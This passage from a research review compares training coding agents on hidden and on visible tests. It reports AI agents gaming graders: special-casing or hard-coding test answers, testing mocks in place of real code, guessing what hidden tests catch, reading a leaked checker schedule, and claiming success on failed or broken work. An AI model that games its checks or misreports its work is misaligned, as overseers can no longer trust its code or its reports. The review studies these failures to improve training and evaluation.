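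| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| ProgramBench | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The count rose everywhere, but on the last two benchmarks the change was small and the agent still averaged fewer than one check per attempt. Other habits changed more. On the training tasks, the number of files and searches before the agent's first edit rose from 27.2 to 40.1. The agent also more often drafted code in its reasoning before writing it to a file.

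Counting only the checks an agent runs after its last edit leaves out much of the checking that matters most. A check that finds a fault usually leads to another edit, so it counts only if the agent runs it again afterwards. Suppose an agent writing calendar code tests five kinds of time range, finds a fault with the fifth, fixes it and reruns only that test. Its count is one, the same as for an agent that runs a single superficial check at the end. The measure describes how agents confirm finished work but is a poor guide to how well they look for faults.

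Ye and colleagues also found that, on their validation tasks, rollouts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than those in which it did not (95% interval 1.8 to 6.6). They compared only rollouts of the same task by the same version of the model, so neither easier tasks nor later training explains the difference. Rollouts with more exploration passed only 0.7 points more often than those with less, and the interval for that difference included zero.

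This is still an association. An agent that has understood a task may be more likely both to write a check and to succeed, and an agent whose program won't start may never get to check it. Those effects would exaggerate the benefit of writing checks. But agents may also write more checks when they are struggling, which would hide some of the benefit.

Even if the whole difference were causal, and training had taken the agent from never writing checks to always writing them, the pass rate would have risen by only 4.2 points, less than half of the 9.7 points it gained on those tasks. So most of the improvement probably came from something other than writing checks more often. Better checks could explain more of it, but the comparison measures only whether the agent wrote and ran a check, not how good the check was.

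### How often finished models write tests

Chen, Peng and colleagues examined 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by six models that had already finished training. The agents used a simple harness whose standard prompt briefly advised them to test edge cases. In the first 3,000 attempts, models differed enormously in how often they wrote a new test file:

| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
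|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The three models that most often wrote test files solved the fewest tasks. But the models also differ in size, training and much else, and a stronger model may need fewer tests, so this result doesn't show that writing tests hurts performance.

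Within each model, the relationship was weaker and less consistent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 84.9% of the tasks it solved and 79.7% of those it failed. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the two rates were almost the same. When agents wrote test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they solved. That fits the idea that struggling agents test more, so a count of tests is a poor measure of how much testing helps.

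For the other 2,000 attempts, the researchers changed the prompt. They told two models to write at least one new test file and two others not to write any:

| Model | Instruction | Tasks where it changed its habit | Tasks solved | Change in points (95% interval) | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | 0.0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −1.0 (−3.4 to 1.4) | −3.7% |
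| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −2.6 (−6.4 to 1.2) | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −1.8 (−5.8 to 2.2) | −32.9% |

No model's success rate changed significantly, but token use changed substantially for every model except Gemini. Kimi K2 Thinking used about half as many input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks, which could be a worthwhile tradeoff for a user who pays by the token.

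These results conflict less with those of Ye and colleagues than they seem to. If writing a check added 4.2 points, Kimi would have lost about 2.9 points by no longer writing test files on 68% of tasks, and DeepSeek would have lost about 3.1. Both losses are well within the intervals. However, GPT-5.2 should have gained 3.9 points, which is outside its interval, and Gemini should have gained about 1.5, which is just outside its own. GPT-5.2's result may differ because it was already checking its work with existing tests and short commands, which the researchers did not count.

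The drop in solved tasks appears larger on the 713 tasks where Kimi and DeepSeek actually stopped writing test files. The two models failed 91 of these that they had solved before and solved 59 that they had failed. But DeepSeek had originally solved 63% of tasks when it wrote a test file and only 40% when it didn't. Choosing tasks where it had written one may therefore have selected attempts that went unusually well, and a second attempt would tend to do worse whatever the prompt.

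### Why prompts do not settle the training question

Telling an agent to write a test file can change how many tests it writes without changing which cases it chooses to test. The untrained Kimi K2.7 Code wrote many tests for default parameters, but all of them used the form that already worked, and asking for one more could easily have produced another of the same kind. Training with hidden tests rewards a check only when it helps produce a correct solution, so it could improve an agent's choice of cases even if the agent wrote no more tests than before.

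The study also prompted models that were already trained, without information about whether each had trained with hidden or visible tests. GPT-5.2 might write few test files because it trained with visible tests, because it trained with hidden tests and became good at quick checks, or for an unrelated reason. SWE-bench Verified leaves limited room for checking to help, because these models solved most of its tasks, some of its tests reject correct work, and models may remember some of the fixes.

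Some of the original attempts also used a different version of the harness or a different route to the model, so Chen, Peng and colleagues avoid attributing the differences to the prompts alone. Their study does show that the number of test files is a bad target. Rewarding agents for writing more of them could make them use many more tokens without producing more correct code.

### Comparing visible tests with held-out ones

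Another measure is how much worse an agent's code does on tests hidden from the agent than on similar tests it could see. A large gap suggests overfitting, meaning the code fits the visible tests better than it fits the task.

The cleanest way to measure this is to split one set of tests at random and show agents only half. Suppose that, over many tasks, their code passes 95% of the visible tests and 85% of the held-out ones. Because the split is random, both halves are equally hard on average, so the ten-point gap must come from the agents' access to the visible half. If the two sets differ in size, the comparison should use the share of individual tests passed, because passing every test is harder in a larger set.

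Such a gap can come from oversights as well as cheating, as with the visible and hidden tests in SpecBench. Either way, passing the visible tests is weaker evidence for a user than it looks.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, used held-out tests to look for reward hacking on 154 hard contest problems. They removed 30% of each problem's tests at random, up to a maximum of ten, and didn't tell the agents. The remaining tests sat in the agent's folder, where it could read, run or edit them. For nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the statement. On the other 145, three commercial agents had these results, with percentages converted to numbers of problems:

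| Agent | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 112 | 2 | 31 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 64 | 6 | 75 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 1 | 53 |

Claude Code's six cases are about 4% of all problems but nearly 9% of those on which it passed the visible tests. The second figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust code that has passed those tests.

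With the nine faulty problems included, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Gabor and colleagues read them and classed seven as reward hacking and three as heuristics that worked on many cases without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Better self-written checks might catch mistakes like these.

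Held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. In three cases, Claude Code used a heuristic that passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the whole collection contained too few difficult cases. A random split can't fix this, because if nobody has written a test with a short meeting inside a long one, neither half will contain one, and the calendar agent's faulty code will show no gap between visible and hidden test results. Some agents also wrote the expected answers into their code but still failed visible tests, so checking only the solutions that passed would have missed them.

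Gabor and colleagues found that a language model reading the submitted code detected reward hacking better than the held-out tests did. They used only this method for the newer models they added, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The method can recognise copied answers, but it doesn't measure how well code works on new cases, so the 2026 results can't be added to the table above.

### Rates for Claude models

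Anthropic measured a similar gap on coding problems that tempt models to special-case tests. It made the hidden tests by slightly altering the visible ones, rather than by splitting a set at random. A general solution should pass the hidden tests, while code that had memorised the expected answers should fail them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports the first results below, and its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports those for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The last column gives the share of attempts that an automated classifier flagged as reward hacking on a larger set of similar problems.

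| Model | Solutions that failed the hidden tests | Attempts flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The fall is probably real, but the choice of problems exaggerates it. Anthropic selected problems where earlier models had often hacked, so those models were bound to do badly. A newer model might have weaknesses on problems that nobody selected. Gabor and colleagues also point out that it isn't clear whether Anthropic's percentages cover all problems or only those where the visible tests passed.

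Anthropic attributes most of the improvement up to Sonnet 4.5 to sturdier training environments and rewards, and to monitoring that caught new shortcuts quickly. It did not compare models trained with hidden and visible tests, so the figures don't show how much hiding tests contributed. They also don't measure how well the models test their own work. Anthropic reports that one of Sonnet 4.5's more common remaining hacks was writing tests that checked a mock, a stand-in for part of a program, instead of the real code. An agent that does this may appear to test its work diligently.

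At rates this close to zero, altered tests can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. They are also weak evidence of how a model handles other temptations to hack. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0% on the hidden tests but hacked 55% of deliberately impossible tasks, or 35% when the prompt discouraged hacking. Claude models from 2026 have done somewhat better on impossible tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% of impossible coding problems and Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%. A prompt against hacking lowered those rates to 37.5% and 20.0%.

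Another 2026 result is more relevant to whether agents verify their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it has completed a task. An agent could improve this way by checking its work more carefully or by describing unfinished work more honestly.

### Comparisons that come close

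A direct test would train the same model once with the grading tests hidden and once with them visible, and compare the results. Several of the experiments already described cover part of this. Gehring and colleagues varied the feedback during training, but their model could not run its own code. Ma and colleagues varied access to the tests only for agents that had already been trained.

FC-SWE comes closer: agents that were shown test output after a failed first attempt ended up slightly better at first attempts, so seeing the output didn't obviously weaken their unaided work. But every agent in the study practised its first attempts with the tests hidden, so the result doesn't show what would happen to an agent that could always see them.

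Mohsin and colleagues found a modest improvement in their agent's own tests, which is some of the best evidence that agents can learn to test when rewarded only for correct code. The result doesn't show whether agents would learn less if they could see the grading tests.

### The experiment that would isolate the effect

The experiment should train the same model on the same tasks in two arms. In one arm, the agent never sees the grading tests. In the other, it can read and run them but not change them. Everything else should be the same, including the reward, the tools, the existing tests and the safeguards against looking up answers.

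The task statements need to be complete. Otherwise the agent that can see the tests could get any missing details from them, and the experiment would partly measure the effect of unfair tasks.

Both arms should use the same amount of compute, measured in generated tokens or processor time, because rollouts may be longer in one arm than the other. The researchers should also choose tasks that agents in both arms sometimes fail. Otherwise the agents with visible tests could improve less just because too few of their groups of rollouts contained both successes and failures.

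Each trained model should then attempt new tasks from projects that were not in the training set, both with and without some tests to run. The final grade should always come from a separate set of tests that neither model has seen, so that special-casing earns nothing. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Training | Success without tests | Success with some tests |
|---|---|---|
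| Hidden tests | 46% | 58% |
| Visible tests | 41% | 58% |

Hidden tests give an advantage of 5 points when the agent works without tests and no advantage when it has some. Subtracting one from the other gives

(46 − 41) − (58 − 58) = 5 points

This pattern would suggest that training with hidden tests helps an agent specifically when it can't see the tests. If the advantage were 5 points in both columns, the agent might instead have become better at programming or at reading task statements, which would also be useful.

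To find out whether the agents' own checks cause the difference, the researchers could run those checks on versions of the code known to be right or wrong. A better tester should reject more of the wrong versions without rejecting more of the right ones. The researchers could also repeat the evaluation with both agents unable to run any code. Most of the advantage should disappear if it came from running checks, but remain if it came from more careful reading, as the FastAPI case might suggest.

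A third arm would help designers who don't want to hide every test. Its agents would see some tests during training but earn their reward on separate hidden ones. If they did as well as agents that saw no tests, the harm would come from grading agents on tests they can see, and designers could safely provide other tests as feedback.

Such an experiment needs far more attempts than most published evaluations use. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 45% and 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,560 independent attempts per arm. If each arm made one attempt at each of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, the difference would have to be about 18 points to have the same chance of being detected. Estimating the difference between the two advantages as precisely as a difference between two success rates takes about twice as many attempts for each cell of the table.

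The experiment also needs several training runs per arm, because two runs with identical settings can produce models of different quality. Six runs, three in each of two arms, would take about 83,000 rollouts if each were as long as the one by Mehta and colleagues. A smaller model would need less compute, but it must be able to write a useful check at least occasionally, since training can only reinforce what some rollouts already do.

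## Errors that agents' own checks miss

An agent that cannot see the grading tests submits its work once its own evidence suggests the work is correct. If that evidence is wrong during training, the agent gets a lower reward. In ordinary use, nobody may notice the error, and the next change may build on it.

### Twenty requests without a verdict

Cuadron and Gupta built their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, to measure what happens then. They divided the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. A language model wrote each request from the tests that the project's developers had added at that point, without seeing the developers' code. Models from three families checked each request against the hidden tests, and a chain entered the benchmark only if the developers' changes passed all of those tests.

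The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation, with the project as the previous request left it. It can write and run tests, and it submits when it judges the work finished. A separate grader then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent never sees the results, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass. Cuadron and Gupta call a submission a silent miss if it fails the tests for its own request. A regression occurs when a test that passed before the submission fails after it.

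Ten models attempted every chain eight times. In the table, a chain is complete if the final project passes every hidden test, even if the agent broke something and later repaired it. The last column counts submissions with a silent miss, a regression or both, from the first attempts only.

| Model | Chains complete | Complete without any failure on the way | Chains with a regression | Submissions with a new failure |
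|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 8.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 8.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 8.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 10.1% |
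| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 12.7% |

On average, the models completed 51% of the chains, and completed 39% without any failure along the way. Agents submitted their work as finished, but 8.6% of submissions across all ten models contained a new failure.

Some of these failures were probably caused by faulty tests. GPT-5.6 reviewed all 4,787 failures and flagged the tests as possibly faulty in a third of them. Claude Fable 5.1 then reran the doubtful cases and judged the tests to be at fault in 795. Excluding those would lower the failure rate from 8.6% to about 7.2%. In 96% of the failures, another model or another attempt passed the same request, which suggests that most were avoidable, though a lucky guess can also pass an unfair test. The projects were also small, and half had no more than 424 lines of code when their first chain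 began.

### What the agents tested and what they broke

The agents ran a test tool before 97% of submissions, and 59% of the failures came after a clean run. Submissions that followed a clean run failed 8.3% of the time, which implies a failure rate of about 9% for the other submissions.

The tests may still have been useful despite that small difference, because the comparison leaves out any fault that a test exposed and the agent repaired before grading. But the difference means that passing these tests is weak evidence that the submitted work is right. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that agents test what they wrote instead of what they were asked to write.

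Regressions were the most common kind of first failure in a chain, at 44%. In 38.5% of first failures, the new feature passed all its own tests and only older behaviour broke, so a grader that ran just the new tests would have accepted the work. Most of these regressions broke something that the same model had built a few requests earlier.

In one case, GPT-5.6 was working on cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels that a programmer puts above a function to change how it is used. Two of them had to register a command even when used alone, and GPT-5.6 built this correctly. Request 9, which began a new conversation, asked for decorators that could be stacked on one function. The agent checked the project's history for earlier behaviour to preserve, saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", and decided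 that there was none. It redesigned them, tested only the stacked form and submitted. Two hidden tests from request 8 then failed.

A test of the lone decorator, saved in the project at request 8, would have exposed the mistake. Agents seldom left such tests. In a sample of 600 submissions from earlier runs, they wrote even a temporary test file for only 10% of the accepted submissions and 22% of the silent misses. Agents did slightly better when they could see the developers' earlier tests, so saved tests would probably help. A designer could train agents on short chains of requests and grade the final project, so that an agent gains from leaving good tests for later requests.

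Outdated tests can also mislead agents. In another chain, Claude Fable 5 found two of the project's own tests failing before it had changed anything. The tests checked for a text format that requests 2 and 3 had replaced, but the updated versions were only in the hidden suite. The agent changed the code to pass the outdated tests, which broke the work done for both earlier requests, and reported that all 87 tests passed. The benchmark's set-up contributed to this error, because developers would normally have updated the tests along with the code. Anyone who hides new tests should therefore remove the old tests that contradict them.

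### How errors accumulate

For each model, the chance of a first failure stayed roughly constant along the chain, between 3% and 6% per request. At 3%, the chance of getting through 20 requests without a failure is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. At 6%, it is 29%. The best and worst models in the table came close to these figures, at 56% and 28%.

Failures have worse consequences than this arithmetic implies. In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta let five models continue after a silent miss and compared how often the next request failed its own tests with the failure rate after work that had passed. Requests that follow a miss tend to be harder, so for three models they also ran the same later requests on the developers' code.

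| Model | Next request fails after verified work | After a silent miss | Same requests on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9% | 30.4% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | – |

The last column is the fairer comparison. There, the unnoticed error accounts for about 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, though the interval for Fable 5 includes zero. Verified agent code, by contrast, caused little trouble. Across eleven models, success on the next request ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code.

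Agents rarely found old errors later. Only 27% of the tests that broke during a chain ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. When three failures were still open, agents failed the next request 34% to 49% of the time, compared with 8% to 12% when none were open. However, chains with three open failures may also have contained harder requests.

### When the code and its check share a mistake

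Wrong code can pass an agent's own check if both are based on the same misreading of a requirement. Requirement 5 of the calendar task is that `merge_ranges` must leave the list it receives unchanged. Suppose an agent takes this to mean only that the list must keep its length and order, and checks only for that. Its code copies the list, sorts the copy, and merges two ranges by changing the end time of the earlier one. But both lists contain the same range objects, so merging 9:00–11:00 with 10:00–12:00 also changes 9:00–11:00 to 9:00–12:00 in the caller's list.

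The agent tests requirement 5 by comparing the number of ranges and their start times before and after the call. This test passes, and would also pass on thousands of random lists.

An agent that understands the requirement can still write a check that misses the bug. It might save a copy of the list beforehand and check that the original still equals the copy. But the copy contains the same range objects as the original, so its first range also changes to 9:00–12:00 and the two lists match. Here the agent makes the same mistake in the code and the check, believing that copying a list copies its contents. A hidden test with 9:00–11:00 written in as the expected value would catch the bug in both cases.

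A hypothetical example shows why most of the errors left after an agent checks its work are ones its checks share. Suppose an agent writes 100 wrong solutions, and 60 of them contain a mistake that its checks also make. If the checks catch 90% of the other 40 and the agent repairs those, 64 wrong solutions remain, including all 60 with a shared mistake. More tests based on the same mistakes could catch at most the other four.

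Review by a model also misses many of these errors. Cuadron and Gupta asked each of the ten models to review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, with the option of writing and running tests. The verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The GPT models were much more lenient with their own work. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models', and they also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations. This may be because a model interprets the request the same way when it writes and when it reviews, or because it prefers its own style.

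Different models also tend to fail on the same requests. When two models both failed in a chain, they first failed on the same request 45% of the time, while about 5% would be expected if the positions of their first failures were independent. Hard requests and unfair tests explain some of the overlap, but the overlap is still a reason not to treat a second model as an independent check.

To correct a misreading of the task, an agent needs evidence from a source other than itself, such as a worked example by the task's author or a real data file. The hidden suite also needs a test that distinguishes the correct reading from the likely wrong one. Reviewing tasks that every rollout fails can also help reveal a misreading the rollouts share.

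### What an outside signal recovers

Cuadron and Gupta tried several remedies besides review. Starting a fresh conversation on the broken project did not help by itself. Changing the harness did not help either. Four models ran part of the benchmark under three other harnesses and completed no more chains, and often fewer.

In the experiment with five models, agents fixed 29% to 45% of their silent misses when they were told that external verification had failed and given one attempt at repair. After a successful repair, the next request failed only 3% to 12% of the time, about as often as after verified work. The repaired misses may have been the easier ones, so the repair may not fully explain this low failure rate.

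When agents received the message after each failed request except the last, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gains ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models, and for three of them the interval included zero. But the repairs took between 47 and 294 extra model calls per chain, and the share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the regressions to the repair starting in a new conversation, where the agent had to work out again what it had built.

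The signal can help even when it is imperfect. In another experiment, the researchers also rejected some correct submissions at random. Rejecting one in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting half erased most of the gain. The agent broke correct code in only 1.4% to 1.7% of these false alarms. This rate is b in the earlier formula for when a check helps, where the example used 30%. However, a rejection without details gives the agent nothing specific to "fix", so a self-written test with a wrong expected value may do more damage.

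### Reasoning about the hidden grader

An agent that knows a hidden grader exists can try to predict it. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed training rollouts and found that agents chose changes by reasoning about the grader in 8.78% of them. Those rollouts passed slightly less often than average, but the correlation with passing was only −0.023 (0 means no association), so the habit made little difference in that environment.

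The category is broad, as the team's example shows. An agent had changed a test file and was deciding whether to restore it. Restoring it would make the visible tests fail, so the agent wondered whether the grader would replace the file or run its own tests. The agent was partly speculating about the grader and partly asking a sensible question about what the instructions required.

Anthropic has reported similar behaviour in its own models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model choosing what to submit from "a guess about what a hidden test would catch", according to *Deconstruct* (2026), a critique of the card's human-like language. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the growth of such speculation the most concerning trend in the model's training. For the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again called the rate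 of reasoning about being graded "significant". Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on grader awareness that the model did not put into words. A review that relies on what agents write, as the Qwen Team's seems to, could therefore undercount such cases.

An agent can reasonably consider what hidden tests might cover, but it can also use a guess about them to excuse a known fault. For example, the calendar task's statement doesn't mention an empty list. An agent might think that a hidden test probably covers one, look at how the library's other functions treat empty lists, and return an empty list. That choice rests on evidence from the project, and the agent would have made it for a user who had no tests. A second agent might notice that its function changes the caller's ranges but submit it anyway because it guesses that the tests only compare the returned list.

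Designers can test whether an agent's reasons for its choices depend on the grader by running the same task with and without a mention of hidden tests. If the agent handles unstated cases worse without the mention, it was working to satisfy the grader.

An agent used such information in the false-alarm experiment. Cuadron and Gupta had accidentally left the schedule of false alarms in a folder that the agent could read, and GPT-5.6 opened at least one of the files in 13% to 19% of attempts. It answered 11.3% of the false alarms by resubmitting its work unchanged. When the researchers sealed the files and repeated the experiment, the figure fell to 1.4%. Resubmitting was the right response, but the agent had reached it by reading about the checker instead of rechecking its code.

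Unfair tests reward agents for guessing what the grader checks, so repairing those tests removes part of the incentive. Penalising agents for mentioning the grader in their reasoning looks riskier. Desai and colleagues cite evidence that reading agents' reasoning catches reward hacks that outcome checks miss, but that this works less well once agents are trained against it. It seems safer to use mentions of the grader to find faulty tasks.

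*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) notes that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. It could also influence how agents check their work. An agent might test carefully only when it suspects it is being graded, and so look more reliable in training than it is in use.

### Whether completion reports become more accurate

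When an agent trains with hidden tests, the grader scores only the code, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent reports its doubts accurately. For example, if two calendar rollouts submit the same faulty function, they earn the same reward even if the agent reports in one that every case works and in the other that it never tried nested ranges. Training this way gives the agent practice at acting under uncertainty, but it may not teach the agent to recognize when its work is doubtful.

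Training could favour confident reports. Group-relative training reinforces all the text in a successful rollout, including a closing claim that everything works. If agents make that claim more often when they have succeeded, training makes it more likely in general, whether or not the work is correct.

Evidence from finished models is not encouraging. Cuadron and Gupta sampled 60 silent misses and 60 accepted submissions from each of five models, and counted how often the closing messages claimed success without a hedge:

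| Model | Claimed success after a silent miss | Claimed success after accepted work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.7% | 91.7% |

The rates depend partly on whether a model writes a closing message at all, so comparing across each row matters more than comparing models. GPT-6 Astra's claims of success give almost no information about whether its submissions are correct. If 8.4% of all its submissions fail, about 8.5% of those with a claim of success fail. Fable 5 claimed success more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

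In at least 43 of the 300 silent misses, the agent submitted its work even though a test that later failed in grading was also failing when it last appeared in the agent's own test output. The agent may have assumed that the failure predated its changes. Agents' reports can also be too pessimistic. Desai and colleagues list agents declaring a task infeasible among the common causes of failure on SWE-Marathon.

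The sample doesn't reveal how hidden tests affect reporting, because it doesn't compare models trained with and without them. A designer who wants accurate reports could score them directly. The agent would submit a probability c that its work is correct, and the reward would be

R = y − w(c − y)²

where y is 1 if the work passes and 0 if it fails, and w sets the weight of the report. If the true chance of passing is p, the expected penalty is smallest when c = p, so honesty is the best policy. With w = 0.5 and p = 0.6, an agent that claims certainty expects 0.40, and one that reports 60% expects 0.48. An honest agent expects p − wp(1 − p), which rises with p whenever w is at most 1, so the agent never gains by making its work worse to be surer of the result.

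Hidden tests suit this scheme because an agent that had already run the grading tests would know y and could report 0 or 1 without judging its own work. But the formula rewards an agent for predicting the test result, and on an unfair task correct work may fail. An agent that had followed the calendar statement perfectly would still have to report a low probability if it suspected that a test checked the exact wording of an error message. The reported probability should therefore count only on tasks whose tests reviewers have found fair.
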